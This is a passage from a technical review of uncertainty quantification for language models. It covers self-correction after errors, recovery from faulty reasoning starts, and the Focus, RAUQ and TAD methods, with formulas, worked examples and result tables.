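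| Score | MATH500 | GSM8K | DeepScaleR |
|---|---|---|---|
| *TokUR*, total uncertainty, summed | 80.6 | 75.1 | 83.6 |
| Sequence probability | 79.4 | 73.7 | 82.6 |
| Length of the solution alone | 76.3 | 65.7 | 78.7 |
| *TokUR*, total uncertainty, averaged per token | 57.1 | 70.9 | 56.2 |

Much of the signal comes from solution length. On two of the three sets, preferring shorter solutions alone works nearly as well as *TokUR*, and averaging the score over tokens, which removes the direct effect of length, brings it close to chance. *TokUR* beats sequence probability by only about one percentage point.

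These tests therefore do not show that spikes usually mark the wrong step. Even if spikes did, a model could be uncertain while generating a token and still be confident afterwards, as Llama-3.1 was in the "Spanish" example.

### Training on mistakes and retries

Doubt about a mistake improves an answer only if it leads to a correction. *Physics of Language Models: Part 2.2* (Ye, Xu and colleagues, 2024) separated doubt from correction in an experiment with models trained from scratch on synthetic word problems in which each quantity depends on others. A typical mistake was to begin calculating a quantity before all its inputs were known.

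In models trained only on correct solutions, a simple classifier could tell from the model's internal state whether a quantity was ready to be calculated, with 99% accuracy. When the model was making a mistake, the classifier caught it only about 60% of the time. Ye and colleagues used the classifier to delete suspect sentences and let the model try again. On problems with 23 operations, this raised accuracy only from 78% to 80%.

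Training on mistakes worked much better. The training solutions included false starts, each followed by a marker meaning "go back" and then the correct step. With a 50% chance of a false start at every sentence, accuracy on the same problems rose to about 95%, even though the models had seen fewer problems because the total amount of training text was the same. The models also made few false starts of their own. When trained with a 20% chance of false starts, they went back fewer than 0.3 times per problem on average.

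When a model had already trained on error-free solutions, teaching it to correct errors later was difficult. LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters, did not produce a significant improvement, but fine-tuning the whole model on a large amount of retry data did.

### The self-correction blind spot

Models often leave an error uncorrected in their own text although they would correct the same error in a user's message. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, measured this in 14 open-weight models that do not reason before answering. The errors ranged from "1 + 1 = 3" to flawed solutions of competition problems. Each error appeared once in the user's message and once at the start of the model's own answer, and Tsui defined the blind spot as

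1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's answer / accuracy with the error in the user's message)

The average was 64.5%. Since the models could correct many of these errors when a user made them, missing knowledge can't explain the gap.

However, the comparison changes more than who appears to have made the error. The model has to write a new reply when the error is in a user's message, but when the error is in its own answer, that answer may already look complete. In the "1 + 1" example, the model stopped after "The answer is 3." Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the effect of apparent authorship from the effect of the answer looking complete. Some of the blind spot may therefore be a tendency to stop, which is different from inventing further claims to support a mistake.

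Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3-14B reached the right answer in 11.7% of cases. Adding "Wait" raised this to 86.8%, slightly more than the 84.3% it achieved with reasoning on. All the test items contained errors, so the results do not measure how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a correct answer.

Tsui attributes the blind spot to post-training data. He counted words such as "Wait" and "However" in several common datasets of example answers, and most of the examples contained none. In two datasets written by reasoning models, the median example contained 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. He then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 reasoning examples that included corrections, which reduced its blind spot by 76.0% on average. On school-level mathematics, the blind spot fell from 97.1% to 34.7%.

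This fine-tuning used LoRA, which had failed in the 2024 experiment. Pretraining may explain the difference. Llama was pretrained on a vast range of human text, which includes people correcting themselves and each other, whereas the models in the 2024 experiment were pretrained only on error-free solutions. A small amount of fine-tuning might bring out an ability that Llama already had, but neither study tested this.

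The 64.5% figure applies to inserted errors and probably overstates the problem in ordinary use. Tsui also collected errors that models had made themselves and left uncorrected. When these errors appeared in a user's message, the models fixed only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They may have lacked the knowledge to find the rest.

### Reasoning models with a faulty start

Reasoning models had little or no blind spot in Tsui's tests, and they also usually recovered in a larger experiment. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) started with correct reasoning chains from nine open-weight models. They cut each chain at one of five points, from 10% to 90% of its length, and inserted a wrong step, an invented mathematical fact or some other disturbance. The same model then continued the chain eight times.

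Most models gave the right answer in at least five of the eight continuations on nearly every problem. Earlier disturbances did more harm than later ones. The two strongest models stayed above 99% accuracy even after five wrong steps in a row, when they could reason after each one. Recovering from a wrong step made the reasoning 9% to 32% longer in eight of the models, and almost five times its original length in Phi-4-reasoning-plus.

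In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025), Liao, Chen and colleagues got a much less favourable result with problems from AIME, a difficult American school competition. They took the summary of a correct solution and removed the sentences that gave away the answer. To make a faulty version, they also changed the remaining mentions of the answer by 1 or 10. The model received one of these summaries as its first reasoning step and continued from the word "Alternatively". A 7-billion-parameter model derived from DeepSeek-R1 had an accuracy of 94.8% with the correct version and 28.5% with the faulty one. For Qwen3-8B, accuracy fell from 71.4% to 37.0%.

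The DeepSeek model was also among the nine that von Recum and colleagues tested, so a difference between models can't explain the disagreement. The problems and errors differed, however. Von Recum and colleagues kept only problems that all nine models had solved, and they used wrong steps written by another model, which may have made the errors stand out. Liao and colleagues inserted a nearly complete solution in which only the result was wrong. Their comparison also exaggerates the harm, because the correct version gave the model most of a valid solution. In a separate benchmark of faulty first steps, they found that accuracy fell by at most 11.4%.

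Errors that arise naturally may be harder to escape than inserted ones. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) cut failed solutions by Qwen3-4B at ten points and let the model continue 16 times from each. In the paper's examples, the model often succeeded when it continued from early points, but its success rate dropped sharply at a later point and stayed low. The paper suggests that the drop marks a branching point beyond which recovery is difficult.

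### What separates recovery from persistence

The ability of the model that continues the text strongly affects recovery. Von Recum and colleagues tested this directly by having one model continue another's disturbed reasoning. QwQ-32B, a strong reasoning model, recovered on 97.1% of problems when it took over from the weakest model. The weakest model recovered on only 67.1% when it took over from QwQ-32B. But size alone doesn't guarantee recovery. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) found that short irrelevant passages distracted larger models more than smaller ones.

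Experiments have also found that training on corrections and who appears to have made an error both affect how a model responds to the error. The second effect is hard to separate from the effect of starting a new reply.

The evidence on whether expressing doubt helps models recover is mixed. About 15% of sentences in undisturbed reasoning expressed doubt. The share jumped after a disturbance and returned to normal within about five sentences. When von Recum and colleagues had another model paraphrase the reasoning without changing its content, the share fell to about 7% and accuracy dropped more consistently than after inserted errors. Paraphrasing changes more than the amount of doubt, however, so the drop in accuracy may have another cause. Adding "Wait" after a wrong step improved recovery on logic problems by less than one percentage point, perhaps because recovery was already common.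 Adding it after the start of an unrelated train of thought early in the reasoning improved recovery by 20.5 points.

Three other conditions probably make it easier for a model to recover, though this is still conjecture: the error looks out of place, the model has not yet built a whole solution on it, and the task offers another way to reach the answer. These conditions would explain why the two main studies of faulty starts disagree, but testing them would require varying each one on the same problems with the same model.

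Corrections also make token probabilities harder to use as a measure of confidence. Suppose a model writes a wrong step with a probability of 0.3. If it leaves the error in place and every later token has a probability near 1, the sequence probability stays near 0.3. If it instead writes "Wait" with a probability of 0.2 and corrects itself, the sequence probability falls to 0.06 or less. The corrected solution gets a lower score even though it reaches the right answer.

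## Rules that pass uncertainty along attention links

Some methods use attention weights to estimate which later claims depend on an early mistake. If the current token attends strongly to an uncertain earlier token, these methods pass some of that uncertainty on to the current one. They use fixed formulas, so they need no training on answers labelled right or wrong.

### Focus

Zhang, Qiu and colleagues introduced Focus, an early method of this kind, in *Enhancing Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection with Stronger Focus* (2023). They wanted to check text from GPT-3, but outsiders could not see its attention weights, so a second, open-weight model reads the finished text and supplies the probabilities and attention weights. The scores measure how surprising the text is to this "proxy" model, which may differ from how confident GPT-3 was when writing it.

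Each token first gets a score

h = −log p + 2ᴱ

where p is the probability the proxy gives the token and E is the entropy of its prediction in bits. The second term is the effective number of choices. It is 8 if the proxy considers eight tokens equally likely, and 1 if it is certain. A completely certain token therefore has a score of 1, not 0.

Focus then keeps only the keywords. The language-processing program spaCy picks out nouns and 18 types of named entity, such as people, places and dates. A sentence's score is the average of its keywords' scores, so words like "is" no longer affect it.

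The next step passes uncertainty along. For each keyword i, Focus looks up the attention weight on every earlier keyword j, taking the largest value in any layer or head, and rescales these weights to sum to 1. The penalised score is

ĥᵢ = hᵢ + γ × Σⱼ wᵢⱼ ĥⱼ

where w is the rescaled weight and γ, set to 0.9 in the main tests, controls the size of the penalty. Because the sum uses the penalised scores of earlier keywords, doubt can travel over several links, shrinking at each one.

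In one of the paper's examples, a biography falsely states that the gymnast Mackenzie Caquatto competed at the 2012 Summer Olympics, and repeats this two sentences later. The proxy gave "2012" a much higher probability the second time, with strong attention to the first mention. Suppose the second "2012" has a score of only 1.2, but 80% of its weight is on the first mention, with a score of 6, and 20% on a keyword with a score of 3. The penalty is 0.9 × (0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 3) = 4.9, which raises the score from 1.2 to 6.1. (These numbers are invented.)

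The last step deals with correct words that get low probabilities. After "Caquatto was born in", the proxy divides its probability between years and towns. If "1992" has a probability of 0.10 and all dates together have 0.20, "1992" has a probability of 0.50 among dates. Focus approximates this probability within a type by inserting the type of each named entity before it and ignoring candidates with a probability below 0.01. It also raises the probabilities of rare words, which models tend to underestimate.

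Zhang and colleagues tested Focus on 1,908 sentences from 238 biographies written by a version of GPT-3. The table shows the effect of adding each step, with a 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model as the proxy. The middle columns give the area under the precision-recall curve, in percent. A high value means that a score finds most of the sentences in question and few others.

| Version | False sentences | True sentences | Correlation with human ratings of passages |
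|---|---|---|---|
| Average score of all tokens | 82.1 | 47.2 | 0.51 |
| Keywords only | 83.0 | 45.8 | 0.56 |
| With penalty from earlier keywords | 86.7 | 54.9 | 0.59 |
| With entity types | 88.9 | 65.1 | 0.77 |
| With word frequency | 89.8 | 65.7 | 0.77 |

The penalty improved the detection of both false and true sentences, but the entity types improved the detection of true sentences and agreement with human ratings more. The full method also beat SelfCheckGPT, which compares a text with several sampled alternatives and scored 87.3, 61.8 and 0.69. These results are mainly of historical interest because the models are long outdated and Focus did less well in later comparisons.

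The penalty formula can also make later keywords look more doubtful even when the proxy was certain of all of them. If every keyword has the minimum score of 1 and draws only on the keyword before it, the first four penalised scores are 1, 1.9, 2.71 and 3.44, and later scores approach 10. In one biography, the score of a sentence that repeated a claim with a different year rose from 1.36 to 53.53, and some of that increase may reflect the sentence's late position. Most measures improved as γ, which controls the size of the penalty, rose from 0, but they declined above 0.8.

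### How RAUQ works

A newer method, RAUQ (Recurrent Attention-based Uncertainty Quantification), first appeared in 2025. Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads*, based it on a pattern they noticed in a few attention heads. When they asked Llama-3.1 8B what the king is holding in a portrait of Henry VIII, it answered a falcon, but the right answer is gloves and a dagger. One head in layer 29 gave the preceding token sharply less weight at "falcon" than the fairly high weight it gave elsewhere in the answer. Most other heads gave the preceding token little weight at any point.

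Vazhentsev and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared correct and incorrect answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The difference in attention was largest for the preceding token, smaller for the one before it and almost zero further back. They suggest that a model making something up relies more on general expectations about a topic and less on the words it has just written.

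RAUQ finds suitable heads without knowing which tokens are wrong. In each layer, it picks the head with the highest average weight on the preceding token over the whole answer, since that head's weight has the most room to fall. It then calculates a confidence c for each token:

c₁ = s₁

cᵢ = α sᵢ + (1 − α) Aᵢ cᵢ₋₁

Here s is the token's ordinary probability, A is the chosen head's weight on the preceding token, and α sets the balance between the current probability and the confidence carried forward. For base models, α is 0.2.

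Suppose a model is asked where Australia's parliament is and answers "In Sydney near the harbour". The numbers below are invented. In the last column, "Sydney" has a probability of 0.95 and a weight of 0.6, like the words after it.

| Token | Probability | Weight on preceding token | Confidence | Confidence if sure of "Sydney" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In | 0.95 | – | 0.950 | 0.950 |
| Sydney | 0.30 | 0.2 | 0.212 | 0.646 |
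| near | 0.95 | 0.6 | 0.292 | 0.500 |
| the | 0.95 | 0.6 | 0.330 | 0.430 |
| harbour | 0.95 | 0.6 | 0.348 | 0.396 |

The calculation for "Sydney" is 0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.950 = 0.212, and for "near" 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.212 = 0.292. The doubt about "Sydney" lowers confidence in the later words, but the gap between the last two columns shrinks by about half at each step, from 0.43 to 0.05. Even if every attention weight were 1, only about a tenth of the original gap would remain after ten tokens. RAUQ can therefore pass doubt to the next few words, but hardly at all to a claim several sentences later.

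RAUQ scores the whole answer by averaging −log c over its tokens, which gives 1.00 for the doubtful answer and 0.59 for the other. It repeats this for each layer in the middle third of the network (layers 10 to 22 in Llama-3.1 8B) and keeps the highest uncertainty.

The recursion resembles the earlier equation for unconditional confidence, which can be written p(i) = b + (a − b) × p(i − 1). RAUQ replaces b, the chance of being right after a wrong token, with αs, and a − b, the influence of the previous token, with (1 − α)A. Nothing ensures that these substitutes match the quantities they replace, so c is useful for ranking answers but isn't a calibrated probability.

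RAUQ's formula also differs from the idea behind Focus because more attention to the preceding token always raises confidence, even if that token is doubtful. If the weight on "Sydney" at the word "near" were 0.9 instead of 0.6, the confidence in "near" would rise from 0.292 to 0.343. Low attention is therefore partly a warning sign in itself, and attention only partly measures how much doubt to pass on.

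Confidence also falls with length. In the last column of the table, every token has a probability of 0.95, but confidence drops from 0.950 to 0.396 because the multiplication by α and A applies to every token except the first. A one-word answer therefore looks more certain than a longer one with the same token probabilities.

### Results and running cost

Vazhentsev and colleagues compared RAUQ with other methods on 12 datasets of questions, summaries and translations. The table gives the mean prediction rejection ratio (PRR) for four base models. "Simple Focus" uses the model's own probabilities and attention weights but drops the proxy, the entity types and the word frequencies.

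| Model | Sequence probability | Perplexity | Focus | Simple Focus | RAUQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.342 | 0.370 | 0.331 | 0.345 | 0.413 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 0.291 | 0.331 | 0.264 | 0.300 | 0.335 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0.357 | 0.385 | 0.392 | 0.382 | 0.422 |
| Falcon-3 10B | 0.301 | 0.326 | 0.278 | 0.292 | 0.351 |

RAUQ had the highest mean for every model, but much of its lead over perplexity comes from SciQ, a dataset of science questions. Without SciQ, the lead shrinks to 0.023 for Llama and 0.019 for Gemma, and perplexity is level with RAUQ or slightly ahead for the other two models. Sequence probability, which also favours short answers, did far better than perplexity on SciQ, so favouring short answers may explain some of RAUQ's success there. The results for translation from German are more convincing, because RAUQ beat both perplexity and sequence probability for all four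 models.

Small differences in these averages deserve caution. For Llama's summaries of news articles, RAUQ has a PRR of 0.452 in the paper's main results but 0.157 in a later comparison, apparently with the same settings. Using the lower score reduces RAUQ's mean over all 12 datasets from 0.413 to 0.388.

Vazhentsev and colleagues also removed parts of the formula to see what each contributed. For Llama, the mean PRR was 0.388 when they kept the attention weight but passed no confidence forward, 0.399 when they passed on only the preceding token's raw probability, and 0.413 with the full recursion. When they passed confidence forward without any attention weight, the mean PRR fell to 0.330, well below perplexity's score. In this test, passing confidence forward helped a little, but most of the benefit came from the attention weight.

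Uncertainty propagation matters even less in the version for instruction-tuned models, because α is 0.9 and at most a tenth of the previous token's confidence carries over. This version also replaces the token probability with an entropy-based score. Its mean PRR across the three task types and two models was 0.379, against 0.365 for mean token entropy alone.

RAUQ was better at identifying wrong answers than correct ones. Of the 20 TruthfulQA answers with the highest uncertainty, 19 were wrong, but so were 10 of the 20 with the lowest. Most of the low-uncertainty errors were common misconceptions, which a model may repeat without any early sign of uncertainty.

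RAUQ's main practical advantage is speed. It added 0.3% to the running time on an Nvidia H100 chip, while methods that sample several answers added 425% to 820%. That comparison may not include the slowdown from giving up faster attention software. RAUQ also needs no labelled data, unlike TAD, a trained method that does better than RAUQ on tasks like those in its training data but much worse on others.

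### Averaging attention over all earlier tokens

Looking only at the preceding token seems a poor way to find the source of an error. In *The Map of Misbelief* (November 2025), Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez replaced the attention weight on the preceding token with the average weight on all earlier tokens, including the prompt. Another version used the prompt alone. They also tried averaging all the heads in a layer instead of selecting one, and they tested attention rollout, which multiplies attention matrices across layers to trace indirect links.

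Hajji and colleagues tested six instruction-tuned models on questions about real and invented subjects, and on passages that contradicted themselves or did not contain the answer. Across all the datasets combined, the original RAUQ had an average AUROC of 0.789. Averaging over all earlier tokens and all heads raised this to 0.793. Averaging over all heads but using only the preceding token also gave 0.793, so including the other earlier tokens added almost nothing. They chose α to maximise AUROC on several of the datasets they used for testing, which may have inflated all the RAUQ results.

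The averaging probably removes the information it was meant to capture. Attention weights sum to 1 over the prefix, so with 100 earlier tokens their average can't exceed 0.01, whichever tokens the model attends to. Hardly any confidence then carries over from one token to the next, and c is close to α times the token's probability. If the variant leaves the first token unscaled, as RAUQ does, the uncertainty of an answer with N tokens is approximately

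log perplexity + (1 − 1/N) × log(1/α)

The second term depends only on length. With α = 0.2, it is 0 for a one-token answer and 1.45 for a ten-token answer.

This may help explain the variant's best results. On passages with internal contradictions, averaging over all earlier tokens gave an AUROC of 0.722 for Qwen-2.5-7B, compared with 0.709 for the original RAUQ and 0.504 for perplexity. Hajji and colleagues attribute such gains to the way attention reflects a model's use of the passage. But if right and wrong answers differed in length, the second term alone could have partly separated them. Comparing answers of equal length would help settle this.

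### Errors by position

*HalluEntity* (Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on whether propagation finds errors in the right places. The researchers labelled 18,785 words and phrases, or "entities", in 157 biographies written by ChatGPT. An existing dataset had already split the biographies into short statements and checked each against Wikipedia. GPT-4o matched the statements to the words in the text, and the researchers then checked the labels by hand. About 15% of the entities were false.

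Seventeen open-weight models then scored the biographies. An earlier version of the paper, *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?*, gives these results for Llama 3 8B, using for each method the cut-off that best balanced precision and recall:

| Score | AUROC | Share of flagged entities that were false | Share of false entities flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood (−log p) | 0.57 | 18% | 74% |
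| Entropy | 0.57 | 17% | 86% |
| SAR, which weights tokens by relevance | 0.67 | 26% | 51% |
| Focus | 0.78 | 38% | 66% |

Flagging entities at random would make about 15% of the flags correct, so likelihood and entropy were only slightly better than chance. Focus was the best method for all 17 models, with AUROCs from 0.74 to 0.79. But most of its flags were still wrong. Based on the percentages, it caught about 1,900 of the 2,800 false entities but also flagged about 3,000 correct ones. None of the methods worked well on biographies in which fewer than 10% of the entities were false.

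The error rate rose from 9% in the first six words of a sentence to 25% in the middle and 36% in the last six. Likelihood became less useful towards the end of a sentence because it missed more false entities, although it also flagged fewer correct ones. Focus missed fewer false entities later in the sentence but flagged more correct ones. Yeh and colleagues conclude that propagation reduces overconfidence but can also wrongly penalise correct entities.

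That conclusion is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate propagation because it tested only the complete method. Focus gives every non-keyword a score of zero. If names and dates are more common at the ends of sentences, the keyword filter alone would produce fewer misses and more false alarms there. Running Focus with γ set to zero on the same biographies would separate the filter's effect from that of propagation. Because the penalty tends to grow with each keyword, it could also cause more false alarms late in a sentence without identifying any real dependence.

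Some false alarms start with the basic score. One biography listed an actress's films correctly, but the films could have appeared in any order, so each title had several plausible alternatives and high entropy. Propagation can then pass this harmless uncertainty on to later names.

The results also come from models reading another model's text. ChatGPT, which wrote the text, may have been more or less confident in its errors than the 17 models that read them. "Position" here means place within a sentence, so the experiment does not show whether an error in the first paragraph makes errors in the third harder to detect.

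### Does attention show dependence?

An attention weight connects two tokens without indicating how the claims they belong to are related. In the Caquatto biography, the second "2012" repeats the first, so passing on the doubt makes sense. But a sentence about her place of birth may also attend strongly to earlier facts about her because they concern the same person, and her place of birth may still be right if the Olympic claim is false.

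Corrections cause a more serious problem. When a model writes "Wait, that year is wrong", it probably attends strongly to the wrong year. Focus would then penalise the corrected year for its link to the mistake, although the correction makes the answer more reliable.

An early claim can also affect a later one despite low attention between them, because each token's internal state combines information from earlier tokens and the influence can pass through the words in between. Attention rollout is designed to trace these indirect routes, but it did no better than simple averaging in tests by Hajji and colleagues. They also cite earlier research that found raw attention weights in deep layers to be nearly uniform and only weakly related to other measures of importance. Focus takes the largest weight from any layer or head, so a single head that routinely attends to nearby words can create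 a strong link.

RAUQ's success doesn't show that attention weights identify which claims depend on each other, because a drop in attention can signal an error without identifying its source. Vazhentsev and colleagues replaced the attention weights with scores from integrated gradients, which estimate how much each part of a network contributes to its output. The mean PRR on seven datasets changed only from 0.444 to 0.440. RAUQ therefore doesn't rely on attention weights specifically, but this result doesn't show that either measure identifies dependencies between claims.

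A stronger test would change or hide the earlier claim and recompute the probability of the later one, much as Welch and colleagues did when they hid a model's answer in its reasoning. A large change in probability would show that the earlier claim influenced the later one. To adjust confidence in the right direction, a method would still have to distinguish later claims that build on the mistake from those that correct it.

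## Learning the dependence between tokens from data

Focus and RAUQ each apply a fixed formula to every answer, so they can't learn when an earlier error matters. Trainable attention-based dependency (TAD) replaces the formula with a regression fitted to answers of known quality. Vazhentsev and colleagues published the first version in 2024 and a heavily revised one in November 2025. The paper's arXiv address still leads to the first version, so descriptions of TAD may refer to either version.

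### The 2024 version

In the equation for unconditional confidence, p(i) = a × p(i − 1) + b × (1 − p(i − 1)), the unknown term is b, the chance that a token is right after a wrong one. Solving for it gives

b = (p(i) − a × p(i − 1)) / (1 − p(i − 1))

The right-hand side contains the unconditional confidences, which nobody knows while the model is writing. For the training data, Vazhentsev and colleagues estimated them from reference answers in two ways. The simpler estimate is 1 if a token occurs in the reference answer and 0 otherwise. The other also uses AlignScore, a trained model that rates from 0 to 1 how well two texts agree. When the whole answer has an AlignScore of s, a token gets (1 + s)/2 if it occurs in the reference and s otherwise.

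They then fitted a regression, G, to predict b from the model's probability for the current token, the confidence in the preceding token and the attention weights on the preceding token in every layer and head. In use, TAD needs no reference answer. It puts G in place of b and works through the answer one token at a time:

p(i) = a × p(i − 1) + G × (1 − p(i − 1))

This version stays close to probability theory, but its training targets are erratic. Suppose an answer has an AlignScore of 0.6, so that matching tokens get 0.8 and the others 0.6, and let a be 0.95. For a matching token after a non-matching one, b is (0.8 − 0.57) / 0.4 = 0.575. For a non-matching token after a matching one, b is (0.6 − 0.76) / 0.2 = −0.8, which cannot be a probability. If the confidence in the preceding token is exactly 1, the denominator is zero and the target is undefined. With the simpler estimate, this happens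 after every token that matches the reference. Any implementation therefore has to exclude or adjust these cases.

TAD nevertheless had the best average rank across nine datasets and three models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Most of this success did not depend on the equation. Vazhentsev and colleagues also trained a regression to predict p(i) directly, without solving for b. With Gemma 7b, the full method beat this regression in 15 of 18 comparisons, but the median improvement was only 3.1%.

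### The revised version

In the 2025 version, the equation serves only as motivation, and the regression predicts the confidence in each token directly. Its inputs are

- the model's probability for the current token;
- the probabilities of up to ten preceding tokens;
- the confidences TAD has already computed for those tokens;
- the attention weights from the current token to each of them, in every layer and head.

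For Llama-3.1 8B, which has 32 layers of 32 heads, this adds up to 10,261 inputs.

Every token in an answer now has the same training target, the quality of the whole answer. Vazhentsev and colleagues measured quality with AlignScore on eight datasets, with a similar trained model called COMET on translations, and by accuracy on multiple-choice and mathematics questions.

When tokens share the same target, it is hard to train a method that uses its own earlier results as inputs. If the training data used the true values as the confidences in earlier tokens, each of those inputs would equal the current target. The regression could learn to copy one of them, and it would then fail in use, when the true values are unknown. Vazhentsev and colleagues therefore train in two stages. The first regression uses only token probabilities. The second uses the first one's predictions as the confidences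 in earlier tokens and adds the attention weights as inputs.

The published algorithm does not fully remove the problem. In both stages, it sets the confidence in the first token to the true quality of the answer, so one input still equals the target for the next ten tokens. When the method is used, the first token gets the model's ordinary probability instead. This mismatch could matter most for short answers, where every token is close to the first.

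Once trained, TAD computes a confidence for each later token in turn, using the confidences it has just computed. The uncertainty of the answer is 1 minus the average of these confidences. Summing their logarithms instead worked better on multiple-choice questions but much worse on most other tasks.

Because all tokens in an answer share the same target, TAD's score for a token is a prediction of the quality of the whole answer, made from the information available at that token. Suppose a model writes "Canberra is the capital of Australia and has four million inhabitants", and the answer gets a quality score of 0.5. The correct "Canberra" and the incorrect "four million" then have the same target. A correct word can have a low target because of a later error, which error propagation would not justify.

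Training gives low targets to all the tokens of a bad answer, which also suggests another explanation for the "Spanish" example, where TAD seemed to spread doubt about the first word to the later ones. The regression may have recognised each later token as typical of bad answers without using the doubt about "Spanish" at all. The published tests suit this target because they score whole answers, but they do not show whether TAD can find the false claim in a long answer that is mostly right.

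A long answer also provides many training examples, but they all share one quality score. The training sets contained between 408 and 2,000 answers, far fewer than the 10,261 inputs. To limit overfitting, Vazhentsev and colleagues penalised large weights in the regression and chose the strength of the penalty by cross-validation.

### Results on familiar tasks

For the main comparison, Vazhentsev and colleagues trained and tested TAD on different examples from the same dataset. The table gives the mean prediction rejection ratio (PRR) over eleven datasets.

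| Model | Sequence probability | Perplexity | Next-best trained method | TAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.336 | 0.334 | 0.510 (Sheeps) | 0.545 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0.343 | 0.348 | 0.530 (LookBackLens) | 0.557 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 0.291 | 0.331 | 0.523 (LookBackLens) | 0.563 |

Sheeps is a classifier that uses the model's internal states. LookBackLens compares how much attention the model gives to the prompt and to the text it has generated. Both learn from the same labelled answers as TAD, so they are fairer comparisons than sequence probability, which uses no labels. TAD's lead over them is modest, and in AUROC it shrinks to 0.001 for Gemma (0.806 against 0.805).

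The gains also vary by task. For Llama, TAD's largest advantage was on long answers to medical questions, where its PRR was 0.624, compared with 0.091 for sequence probability and 0.501 for Sheeps. On short science questions, its PRR was 0.488, barely above sequence probability (0.459) and below Sheeps (0.552).

TAD increased the average time per text from 1.30 to 1.37 seconds, or about 5%, while methods that sample five extra answers added 420% to 580%. These figures exclude training. Vazhentsev and colleagues report that training on all the datasets for one language model took more than 750 GPU hours.

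PRR and AUROC both measure ranking, so these results don't show that TAD's scores are calibrated. Averaging predictions of answer quality might produce well-calibrated scores on familiar tasks, but Vazhentsev and colleagues did not report expected calibration error (ECE) or any similar measure. A linear regression can also predict values below 0 or above 1. The researchers tested models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They expect the method to work on larger models but lacked the computing power to test this.

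### How much comes from tracking dependence

TAD could do well because it carries doubt from one token to the next, or because attention weights help to identify bad answers. Vazhentsev and colleagues tested several reduced versions on Llama-3.1 8B:

| Version | Mean PRR |
|---|---|
| Full method, ten earlier tokens | 0.545 |
| Attention weights without probabilities | 0.542 |
| Full method, five earlier tokens | 0.539 |
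| Full method, two earlier tokens | 0.532 |
| Full method, one earlier token | 0.519 |
| One training stage | 0.238 |

The version that uses only attention weights apparently also omits the confidences carried forward. If so, those confidences and the token probabilities together add only 0.003. Vazhentsev and colleagues attribute this difference to recurrence, but the attention-only version did better on four of the eleven datasets. A regression on attention weights therefore provides nearly all of TAD's advantage over sequence probability.

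A version without attention weights would show how well the carried confidences work on their own. The published results for that version have a mean of 0.519, but they are identical to the results for one earlier token on every dataset the two comparisons share. One set of results is probably mislabelled, so they can't be used to judge how well the carried confidences work alone.

The poor result with one training stage is also hard to interpret. According to the published algorithm, the first stage uses only token probabilities. If the one-stage version stops there, it lacks both the attention weights and the second stage, and either omission could explain the low score.

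Another comparison was between TAD, which scores each token, and a small neural network that averages information over the whole answer and predicts its quality once. The network had a mean PRR of 0.511 on seven datasets, against 0.538 for TAD. Vazhentsev and colleagues attribute the difference to TAD's training on tokens and carrying confidence forward. But TAD used linear regression in this comparison. With a neural network, its mean on the same datasets was 0.516, so most of the difference seems to come from the type of regression.

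The linear regression also limits how TAD can use dependence. It multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results, so it can't multiply one input by another, as Focus does with attention and doubt. The 2024 version of TAD could do something similar, because it multiplied G by the doubt about the preceding token. In the revised version, an uncertain earlier token has the same effect on the score however much attention it receives. A neural network could learn to combine attention and doubt, but using one lowered TAD's mean PRR from 0.543 to 0.530, perhaps because there were too few training answers.

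Attention contains some information about dependence. *Attention-Discounted Adaptive Sampler for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) measured this in models that start with blanks and fill them in over many steps. The experiment filled in one blank and recorded how much the predictions for other blanks changed. Attention to the filled blank had an average correlation of 0.20 to 0.44 with the size of the change, depending on the setting. Across all pairs of blanks, the correlation was 0.28 to 0.55 for attention alone and 0.78 to 0.84 when combined with the model's uncertainty about the filled blank. These models work differently from those that write one token at a time, but the result suggests that a method for tracking dependence should combine attention with uncertainty, which TAD's linear regression can't do.

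The attention weights may also help TAD because a regression could use a drop in attention as a direct sign of an error. When Llama wrongly named the Sahara as the largest desert in the world (Antarctica is larger), one head in a late layer gave the preceding token much less attention than usual at the words "The Sahara". RAUQ relies on the same kind of drop.

Some evidence supports this explanation. Replacing TAD's attention weights with integrated gradients, another measure of influence, lowered its mean PRR on six datasets from 0.615 to 0.483. If TAD mainly needed a measure of which earlier tokens mattered, the gradients should have worked nearly as well. However, they did work nearly as well as attention weights in RAUQ, so the evidence is mixed.

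### Transfer to new tasks

TAD needs labelled answers, and users often have none for the task they care about. To test transfer, Vazhentsev and colleagues trained TAD on 300 examples from each of several question-answering datasets, leaving out the one used for testing. They also tested the method on summaries and translations after training it only on questions. These are the PRR values for Llama-3.1 8B:

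| Test data | Sequence probability | TAD, trained on the same dataset | TAD, trained on other questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage (CoQA) | 0.262 | 0.392 | 0.283 |
| Science questions (SciQ) | 0.459 | 0.488 | 0.529 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 0.527 | 0.632 | 0.565 |
| Multiple choice (MMLU) | 0.535 | 0.724 | 0.512 |
| School mathematics (GSM8k) | 0.310 | 0.557 | 0.278 |
| Very short news summaries (XSum) | 0.303 | 0.550 | 0.259 |
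| Chat summaries (SamSum) | 0.107 | 0.535 | 0.184 |
| Longer news summaries (CNN) | 0.329 | 0.444 | −0.103 |
| German-English translation (WMT19) | 0.459 | 0.592 | 0.087 |

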